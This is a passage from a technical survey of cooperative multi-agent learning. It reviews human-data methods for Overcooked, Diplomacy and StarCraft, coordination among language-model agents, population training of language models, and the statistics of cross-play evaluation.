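over all recorded situations $s$ and human actions $a$. The researchers then freeze this imitation and train a new agent as a best response to it. The second step matters because the imitation copies people's mistakes, while a best response learns to work around them.

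The resulting agent was more flexible than the self-play agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used both pots. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but usually followed the person's choice of direction when carrying onions. When paired with people, it scored higher than both the self-play agent and the agent from population-based training in three of the five kitchens, and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, it scored significantly more with a person than two people scored together.

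The imitation was reliable only in situations like those in its small set of recorded games. Elsewhere it sometimes repeated one action forever, such as walking into its partner, so the researchers made it act at random after three steps in the same place. A planning program that relied on the imitation got stuck in loops when partnered with the test proxy, even though the imitation and the proxy had learned from the same group of players. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitation was a very poor model of people, and the researchers think this limited the final agent's performance.

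Training with a good imitation of a human can also cause problems. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent imitation from the start let it do the cooking and never learned to play well themselves, so the researchers began with self-play and gradually switched to the imitation. Because the imitation never adapts to its partner, the agent also can't learn to take advantage of how people adapt.

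The researchers excluded 41 games with people, many because the person was obstructing or testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).

### Partners with hidden preferences

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) assume that people care about things other than the score, and they use no recordings of people. Partners in pools such as Fictitious Co-Play's vary in convention and skill, but all have trained to maximize the same reward.

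In one of their kitchens, Distant Tomato, the team can serve soups of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only onions, and so did the agent trained with that pool. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot and made the soup worthless.

Hidden-utility self-play gives each partner its own reward,

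$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has occurred, such as someone picking up a tomato, and the program draws the weights $w_k$ at random. This is a more systematic form of the random reward shaping described earlier. The partner trains to maximize $R_w$ alongside a second agent that maximizes the game's real score. The researchers trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 whose event counts differed most, and added 18 partners from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP). Keeping all 36 made the final agent worse in two of three kitchens, apparently because the pool then contained many near-duplicates.

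The researchers also prove that every fixed policy is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward, but this guarantees little in practice. A hidden reward that is always zero works for every policy, because it gives the partner no reason to prefer one over another, but training with that reward wouldn't produce any particular policy. The pool's actual coverage depends on the events the designer chose to list.

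The table shows average scores with hand-written partners that have strong habits.

| Kitchen and partner | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | Hidden-utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato, only fills pots with tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato, fills pots with tomatoes and delivers soup | 177.9 | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Counter Circuit, puts onions on every counter | 63.7 | 88.9 | 107.5 |
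| Many Orders, fills pots with tomatoes and delivers soup | 329.1 | 328.1 | 324.5 |

The researchers kept these partners out of the training pool. But random event rewards tend to produce partners like these, which do only one thing, so the test suits the method. With imitations of people in Counter Circuit, the hidden-utility agent scored about the same as the MEP agent (107 and 109 from the first starting position).

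Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent. Then they tried to score as much as possible. In Distant Tomato, the hidden-utility agent was the only one that ever added a tomato to a pot that already held some, which it did 1.41 times per game on average. It still scored about as well as the others with people who preferred onions (340, compared with 325 to 344). In Many Orders, it scored 383 and the others scored 317 to 324, mainly because it used a middle pot that they tended to ignore.

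### A generative model of partners

A pool of 36 partners is still a list of 36 points in a large space of possible styles. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a model that can produce new partners in between. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder $q$ reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarizes the player's style in a vector $z$ of 16 numbers. The decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Together they maximize

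$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so a vector drawn from that distribution is likely to describe a plausible player. To train the final agent, the program draws a new $z$ before each game and uses the decoder as the partner.

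The recorded games can come from a simulated pool, from people, or from both. To use both, the researchers train the model on 100,000 games from a simulated pool and fine-tune it on at most a few dozen human games. They then encode the human games, average the resulting vectors to get $\bar{z}$, and draw partners from a normal distribution centred on $\bar{z}$ instead of zero.

Eighty people recruited online tested nine agents in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, which has the same floor plan but adds tomatoes. The table gives average scores in one-minute games. CoMeDi is the pool-building method that combines a cross-play penalty with mixed-play.

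| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, original partners | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, original partners | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP pool and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

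In the "human games" row, the original partner is a behavioural clone. GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although the gain with the MEP pool in Counter Circuit was not significant ($p = 0.64$). It lowered the score only in the kitchen with more strategies, when it learned from human games alone.

Liang and colleagues state that their best agent beat the strongest competitors by 60% and 43%, but the averages they report give leads of 20% and 9%. The 9% lead, over behavioural cloning play in Multi-strategy Counter, was not significant ($p = 0.43$). They report no significance test for the gain from adding human games to the MEP pool. That gain was 10 points in Counter Circuit and about 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, where it was only slightly larger than its standard error.

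The CoMeDi scores in Multi-strategy Counter show that when a strategy is missing from the pool, the final agent can lack it too. No policy in that pool used tomatoes, although using them is an ordinary human preference. When one cook makes onion soup and the other tomato soup, they can ruin a pot for the rest of the game. CoMeDi avoids pools that contain both styles, probably because its safeguard against sabotage, mixed-play, requires a policy to earn reward from positions that two policies created together. GAMMA can blend the styles in its data, but its generative model learned from games without tomatoes, so none of its partners used them either. The agent trained on the pool and the agent trained with GAMMA's partners both did badly with people.

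Fine-tuning on a small amount of human data can also damage a model that already works. In an early trial, the model scored 34 in Multi-strategy Counter when the researchers fine-tuned all of it, compared with 104 when they fine-tuned only the decoder. A stronger penalty on the vectors largely fixed the problem.

### Diplomacy from scratch

The board game Diplomacy tests whether human data still matters when players are both allies and rivals. Seven players compete on a map of Europe for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at once. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal only through their orders. If nobody wins, player $i$ with $C_i$ centres scores $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. Seven equally good players each average 14.3%.

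Attacks usually need support, and a support order works only if it matches the other unit's move exactly. Suppose two players would both gain by attacking a third, in either the north or the south. If one supports an attack in the north while the other moves south, the attack fails. Although the game as a whole is zero-sum, each plan is a convention, as in the lever game.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. Its score was 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was still exploitable, since a program trained only to beat it won 86% of their games.

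In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. The agents built from human data were DipNet, which imitates people, and SearchBot, which adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. DipNet learned from about 150,000 games, according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020).

| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
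|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 3.2% or 7.5% |

DORA scored below average among SearchBots, but a SearchBot did far worse among DORAs, which weakness in DORA alone would not explain. The results are consistent with each group playing well by its own conventions, and the last row suggests that separate DORA runs also settle on different conventions. The same method did much better when it started from human conventions. An agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots when it began with networks trained on human data and kept using the original human-imitation model to choose candidate moves during training.

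### A penalty for leaving human play

Starting from human play doesn't ensure that an agent stays close to it. The remedy in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) is a penalty during planning. Player $i$ maximizes

$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\tau_i$ is now a frozen imitation of human play, and

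$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

measures how far the agent's choices depart from it. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\left(Q(a)/\lambda\right).$$

When two moves are equally good, the agent therefore chooses each as often as people do, which is what a player needs when several conventions would work. It departs from human habits only when doing so gains it something. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. The agent then plays B 11% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 23% with $\lambda = 0.1$, and almost 100% with $\lambda = 0.01$.

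Bakhtin and colleagues built their 2022 agent, Diplodocus, on this formula. During planning, it treats every player's $\lambda$ as unknown and draws it from a range of values, so some players stick closely to the imitation policy while others play more freely. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with a low $\lambda$. Behavioural cloning play is an extreme case, in which the agent has $\lambda = 0$ and everyone else has an infinite $\lambda$. The researchers also trained such an agent, called BRBot.

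"Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning" compared agents with the same network design in a mixed group of programs, then tested four of them in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
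|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point | 15% | – |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and candidate moves in training | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with some players almost free of it | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with every player closer to human play | 28% | 27% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

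The standard errors in the tournament were about 4 percentage points, so the researchers don't claim that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is much clearer in games among programs. The researchers attribute the lead to the imitation policy blundering more often than real people do, because a best response learns to count on those mistakes. The gap between DORA and the other three agents is stronger evidence that human data helps.

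### What human replays did for AlphaStar

AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded games by StarCraft II players in the top 22%. Its agents were first trained to imitate these games. In later training, they were penalized for departing from that imitation, and in some games they earned extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data by adding them one at a time, in the same simplified setting as their other experiments and without exploiters.

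| Human data used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point | 1,020 |
| Starting point and penalty | 1,400 |
| Starting point, penalty and human build orders | 1,540 |

Zero on this scale is the score of a program that never acts, and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418, so the agent trained without human data had barely learned to play. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning raised the imitation agent's score by only 84 points. Adding the penalty, which kept the agent near human play, raised it by another 380.

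Human data helps in StarCraft for a different reason than in Diplomacy. A two-player StarCraft game is zero-sum, so an agent doesn't need to share its opponent's conventions, but it has trouble finding good strategies at all. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use them well. Human games show that such strategies exist. The experiment doesn't prove that StarCraft requires human data, since a longer run might have got further, and DORA learned two-player Diplomacy without any.

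### The case for doing without

Strouse and colleagues presented Fictitious Co-Play as a way to avoid collecting human games. Their agent did better with people than behavioural cloning play did, although the human model used for behavioural cloning play had learned from very few games. Liang and colleagues found the reverse, with behavioural cloning play scoring about twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit and two and a half times as much in Multi-strategy Counter.

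That comparison is not fair to Fictitious Co-Play either, because the pool came from 8 self-play runs instead of 32. Pool size probably explains only part of the difference, since Strouse and colleagues' agent still did fairly well with a pool from four runs. Implementation also matters a great deal. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented Fictitious Co-Play, it scored over 90 with a human proxy in Counter Circuit, where the best published result for any method had been about 55.

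The MEP results are more informative, because that pool was strong and used no human data. Its agent scored 76 to behavioural cloning play's 54 in Counter Circuit, but 64 to its 85 once the kitchen had a second ingredient. Human data seems to help more when a game has more workable strategies, because a pool is then more likely to miss the ones people use. Diplomacy fits this pattern, but DORA trained only by self-play, so its failure doesn't rule out that a varied pool could succeed without human data. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that no method without human data had been shown to compete with people in a large game that involves cooperation.

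Recordings of games between people don't show how someone behaves with an unfamiliar machine. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the imitation model on them.

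## Population training of language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers often refine it by reinforcement learning. An agent built on one reads a written description of a game and replies with a move or a program. Two such agents share a human language and much of their training data, so they might also share conventions that networks trained from scratch do not. Most tests of this possibility leave the models' weights unchanged. In these tests, self-play means pairing copies of one model, and cross-play means pairing different models or programs from separate attempts.

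### How groups of copies settle on a name

In the naming game, two players each pick a name and gain if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, formed groups of 24 copies of one model and repeatedly paired two members at random. Each picked one of ten letters as the name, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw only its own last five games and did not know it belonged to a group.

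For each of the four models tested, groups of agents came to use a single letter. Different groups of the same model could settle on different letters, much as separate self-play runs do, but groups settled on some letters far more often than others. This bias can arise even when individual agents start without one. Choosing between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M in 50.8% of its first games. After playing M and meeting Q, then playing Q and meeting M, it picked M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it picked Q only 45.1% of the time. An equivariant policy would give the same figure in both cases.

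Such a bias can help separate groups agree with each other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who measured four models' choice probabilities and used them to simulate much larger groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement under the same conditions chose the same word. Separately formed groups of one model would therefore be compatible, but the preferred word differs between models.

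Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the name the group had rejected. With one model, these agents needed to make up only 2% of the group to overturn the weaker of two conventions, while with another model they needed to make up 67% to overturn the stronger one. The study did not mix different models in a group.

### Pairing different models

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired different models in a version of the cat/dog game where revealing the pet leads to a safe score of 5. Each model was told that it would play with an unfamiliar partner, yet the average cross-play scores were well below 5.

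Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat", which worked when it played with copies of itself. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean "dog". Each model's written reasoning described its own interpretation as the natural one. Several other models turned the light on regardless of which pet they saw, so the signal carried no information.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, had revealed the pet in about 75% of games. Once told, it did so in only 5% and turned on the light in the rest. More capable models didn't reliably do better either. Qwen3-14B chose the safe plan, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light.

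The models also wrote programs to play these games, many of which relied on alphabetical or numerical order. This worked very well in one small game where letters had to match numbers, because every model matched the first letter with the first number. Methods that ignore the meaning of labels get only a lower, safe reward there. But in the cat/dog game, some programs matched "cat, dog" with "on, off", while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

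Labels and rewards can also favor different choices. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another carried a big red arrow. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while all six written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow, though either rule would work if everyone followed it.

The researchers' remedy, which resembles Other-Play, was to add a short text to every prompt telling the model to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace and any division of roles that could be reversed. All the models tested then revealed the pet. Across nine games, the text reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2, mostly when copies played each other. But it also made agents choose a safe option when they could have formed a convention during the game. For the written programs, it narrowed the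 gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games.

The result in full Hanabi is more encouraging, though the test is weaker. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) formed teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, whereas the scores of mixed teams of Hanabi networks often collapse.

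These models may have had few private conventions to lose. Off-belief agents score almost 21 in two-player Hanabi using only the literal content of hints. Both models scored far lower, even though Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. The test also covers only one pair of models.

### Programs written for an unknown partner

Newer models can do much better when they have time to test their work. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write and revise a program that plays a game with an unfamiliar partner. The models could run their programs only in self-play and had no access to the internet or the game's source code. They wrote the cooperator itself, whereas the language models used by Teiletche and colleagues wrote training partners.

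The table gives average cross-play scores in the newer version of Overcooked. Each model wrote its programs in six separate attempts. The earlier methods are self-play, self-play with added starting states, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play.

| Kitchen | Best of four earlier methods | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
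| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time convention, simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time convention, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In the simple grounded-coordination kitchen, a cook can give up some reward to press a button that reveals the recipe, so the choice is much the same as in the cat/dog game. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 138 there in self-play and 137 in cross-play, as one would expect if they press the button instead of relying on a code the way self-play agents do.

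Programs written by different models also worked together, and scored higher on average than the earlier methods did when agents from separate runs of the same method were paired. Prior knowledge of the kitchens doesn't easily explain this, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, no model could reconstruct one exactly, and the programs also did well in two newly designed kitchens.

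In most of Hayler and colleagues' tests, older models wrote each program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues found that repeated revision was essential for consistently high cross-play. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its programs against, in effect creating a small partner pool. The instructions mattered too, as more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play when asked for the highest self-play score instead. These results don't show that newer models coordinate well when they choose each move directly. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote compatible Overcooked programs, but as a player in the cat/dog game it revealed the pet far less often than GPT-5.2.

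The researchers also tested the programs in two-player Hanabi with bots trained on human games and with a hand-written bot that follows the H-group conventions, a system that human players use.

| Agent | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy IPPO | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
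| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Networks guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Even without a description of the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs did much better with the H-group bot than the trained networks did. Shared training data probably helped, since the four models tested could recall most of these conventions when asked. The last row comes from ordinary high-entropy self-play with an added penalty for choices that differ from those of a program that follows the conventions. The program supplies a convention that people use, and self-play improves how well the network carries it out. The penalty is similar to the one used in Diplomacy for departing from human play, except that it is based on a written description instead of recorded games.

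### A Hanabi agent that reads text

Text can also help an agent trained from scratch for one game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3D2, which reads the cards and possible moves as short sentences. A small pretrained language model encodes the situation and each move separately, and the rest of the network estimates each move's value. Because the list of moves can vary in length, the same agent can play games with two to five players.

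R3D2 learns by ordinary self-play, with no partner pool and no list of symmetries. The table shows average scores in two-player games that pair agents from different runs, calculated from the researchers' cross-play matrix. There are three agents for each method.

| | Self-play | Other-Play | Off-belief | R3D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 15.8 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| **Other-Play** | 15.4 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
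| **Off-belief** | 3.6 | 4.4 | 24.1 | 10.8 |
| **R3D2** | 6.5 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 23.7 |

R3D2 agents play as well with other R3D2 agents as with copies of themselves. The researchers suggest that text makes the game's symmetries easier to learn, since swapping two colours changes only a few words. A version that read text but chose from a fixed list of moves had lower cross-play scores, so text alone was not enough.

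Sudhakar and colleagues conclude that R3D2 can collaborate with agents trained by other algorithms. It does so better than off-belief agents, but its scores of 6.5 to 10.8 out of 25 are still poor, and the self-play and Other-Play agents score much higher with each other than with R3D2. Training one agent on two- to five-player games at once raised its scores with self-play and Other-Play agents by only about 0.3 points and lowered its score with off-belief agents to 9.3.

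Ramesh and colleagues trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, without having it play during training. Another language model rated the possible moves in recorded games, and the trained model earned reward based on those ratings. After training, teams of its copies scored 7.5 points more in Hanabi. In another game, ten agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target, and their success rate rose from about 61% to 72%. Neither result shows whether training made the model better with unfamiliar partners, because the mixed teams did not include it.

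### Self-play in competitive language games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. Each side earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. All of the model's parameters are trained, and it never plays against past checkpoints.

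The two sides may have unequal chances, so the program keeps a running average of the reward for each game $G$ and role $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p},$$

where $R_p$ is the result and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. Training uses the difference $A_{G,p}$, so winning from a favourable position counts for less. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning.

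The main aim was to improve general reasoning. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight mathematics and science tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%. Models that already had more training gained much less; a DeepSeek reasoning model, for example, rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

There is less evidence about new opponents. The trained Qwen model played against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it had not met in training. Its average win rate across six games was 59.5%, up from 18.7% before training. But the untrained model did worse than random play in noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, so part of the gain came from learning to play at all. The standard instruction-following version of the same model, without this training, won 57.6%.

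Self-play also improved reasoning more than training against a single fixed opponent. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised the model's win rate against it from 0% to 62.5% but improved reasoning less, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to exploit that opponent. They did not compare self-play with a varied pool or a league, so the experiment doesn't show whether a population would have done better with the same compute.

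During self-play, the model won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. That win rate doesn't show whether it could still beat much older versions, or how much an exploiter could gain. The main experiments didn't include a trained exploiter, although Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

### Populations of adapters

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trains a population of adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a shared language model whose own weights stay frozen. Four teacher adapters write programming problems, four student adapters solve them, and a program checks the answers.

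Each teacher is paired with one student at a time. If a fraction $\rho$ of the student's attempts at a problem succeed, the teacher receives a reward of $1-\rho$, but it receives 0 if every attempt fails and −1 if the problem is invalid. Students receive 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The program favours even matches, using a version of AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play. Every ten steps, it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the best adapters. All current members keep learning, and there are no frozen opponents.

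In the comparison method, one adapter both writes and solves the problems. It increasingly wrote problems it could reliably solve, and by step 100 it had produced a program that only multiplied a number by three. The population's problems kept getting harder. The table gives scores on ten programming and mathematics tests, and each population's score is the average of its students' scores.

| Training | Adapters | Average of ten tests | LiveCodeBench |
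|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| Single adapter | 1 | 42.3% | 16.5% |
| One teacher, one student | 2 | 45.4% | 17.3% |
| Four teachers, four students | 8 | 45.5% | 27.4% |
| Eight of each, half as many steps | 16 | 42.5% | 20.9% |

One teacher and one student did as well on average as four of each, so most of the average gain seems to come from separating the two roles rather than from having a population. The larger group's clear advantage was on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that the population beat the single adapter on every mathematics test, but in their detailed results it scored lower on two of the seven, AIME 2024 and GSM8K.

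The comparison doesn't use equal total compute. Each adapter had the same training budget, so eight adapters together received eight times as many updates as one. Sharing the frozen model kept the increase in running time to 31%, but the researchers did not include a run in which one adapter received the whole population's budget.

They also did not measure robustness to new partners. Students performed differently with different teachers, but all those teachers came from the same training run. A cross-play test would give the students problems written by teachers from another run.

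## What cross-play tests measure

An agent counts as robust if it scores well with partners or opponents it didn't train with. How much a good score proves depends on where those partners or opponents came from. The table lists the usual cooperative tests, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test partners | What a high score shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds of the same program | Separate runs reach compatible policies | The policies may share habits that come from the program |
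| Other implementations of the method | Agreement doesn't depend on coding details | Agents trained by another method may play differently |
| Agents from other algorithms | The agent can work with some conventions it didn't develop | The score depends on which algorithms are in the test |
| Human proxies | The agent can follow some human conventions | A proxy may react to strange play as no person would |
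| People | The agent works with people like the participants | Other groups may play differently, and small studies are imprecise |

### What an average leaves out

An agent can have a high average score and still fail completely with one partner. An agent that scores 24 in Hanabi with nine partners and 0 with a tenth averages 21.6, which is higher than the average of an agent that scores 21 with all ten. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the ordinary self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained averaged 59 in cross-play, with a standard deviation of 57. Some pairs did as well as pairs that had trained together, and others failed entirely. The lowest score and the share of failed games show such failures. A score of zero still needs interpreting, because Lauffer and colleagues showed that it can come from sabotage instead of incompatible conventions.

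Wolski and colleagues observe that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a test with few seeds can miss a cluster. If each run is equally likely to converge to either of two incompatible conventions, there is a 1/8 probability that four runs will all converge to the same one and make the method look perfect. With eight runs, the probability is 1/128.

### Why the error bars are often too small

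With $S$ seeds, the cross-play matrix has $S(S-1)$ off-diagonal entries. Researchers usually calculate the standard error as if these entries were independent measurements, but each agent appears in $2(S-1)$ of them, so one bad run lowers many entries at once. Forkel and colleagues point out that this dependence biases the usual standard error but not the average.

A simple model shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a pair's score is a constant plus a contribution from each agent, $X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j$, and the contributions are independent with variance $v$. The average over all pairs is then $\mu + \frac{2}{S}\sum_i a_i$, and its variance is $4v/S$. The usual formula instead gives, on average,

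$$\frac{2(S-2)}{S(S^2-S-1)}\,v.$$

With ten seeds, the true variance is $0.4v$ and the formula gives about $0.018v$, so the reported standard error is 4.7 times too small.

Forkel and colleagues propose using each agent in only one pair. Ten agents then give five independent scores, and the usual formula works. In this model, this loses no precision, because the average of five pairs also has variance $0.4v$. If scores also depend on the particular combination of agents, averaging the whole matrix is more precise but needs a different error calculation. Partly to match earlier work, they still applied the usual formula to overlapping pairs for their main Hanabi results, so the standard error of 0.02 on their record score is probably too small.

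Simmons and colleagues keep all the pairings and estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole agents and whole partners, keeping all of an agent's games together. Their main comparison covered 96,000 games but only ten trained agents per method. Playing more games makes each entry more precise, but it doesn't replace training more agents.

### Other implementations

Two companies that agree on a learning method would each write their own code. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by training Other-Play agents for the card game Yokai with 22 versions of a program, which differed in network type, entropy coefficient, learning-rate schedule, initial weights and several other details. Each version ran with eight seeds, producing 176 policies. The researchers discarded 11 versions that averaged less than 5 points in self-play and compared the rest.

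The two averages given earlier, 4.89 points within a version and 4.85 across versions, had 95% confidence intervals of 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, respectively. The test could have missed a gap of about 0.3 points, but not a collapse like the ones between separate Hanabi runs.

Discarding the weak versions is reasonable, since a designer can see a poor self-play score before releasing an agent. The more serious limit is that one team produced all the variation by changing known settings, while independent teams might interpret the same description in ways that this team didn't think to test. The study also covers only one game, one coordination method and one algorithm.

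In one of the versions that Wolski and colleagues kept, three of the eight seeds were clearly weaker than the rest. They argue that these seeds would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings if every seed played every other. The weaker seeds would appear in 18 of the 28 pairs, or 64%, but the expected share is also 64% if each seed plays in only one randomly chosen pair. Using independent pairs therefore corrects the error estimate but does not change the expected average.

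### Other algorithms

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, tested whether agents can also work with partners that a different algorithm trained. They define an algorithm's inter-algorithm score as

$$J_{\text{inter}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \alpha,\; \pi_j \sim \beta,\; \beta \neq \alpha}\left[J(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the algorithm under test and $\beta$ is any other algorithm in the pool. They collected 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had every pair play 2,500 games, almost 41 million in total.

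Any-Play trains two players with different roles. At the start of each game, the first player receives a random number, and both earn extra reward if the second can work out the number from how the first plays. The first player therefore learns many styles, and the second learns to accommodate them. Only the second player takes part in the tests.

In the table, SAD is the self-play algorithm to which Hu and colleagues added Other-Play. The partners in the last column come from only three algorithms, none designed for coordinating with strangers.

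| Training method | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Ordinary self-play algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

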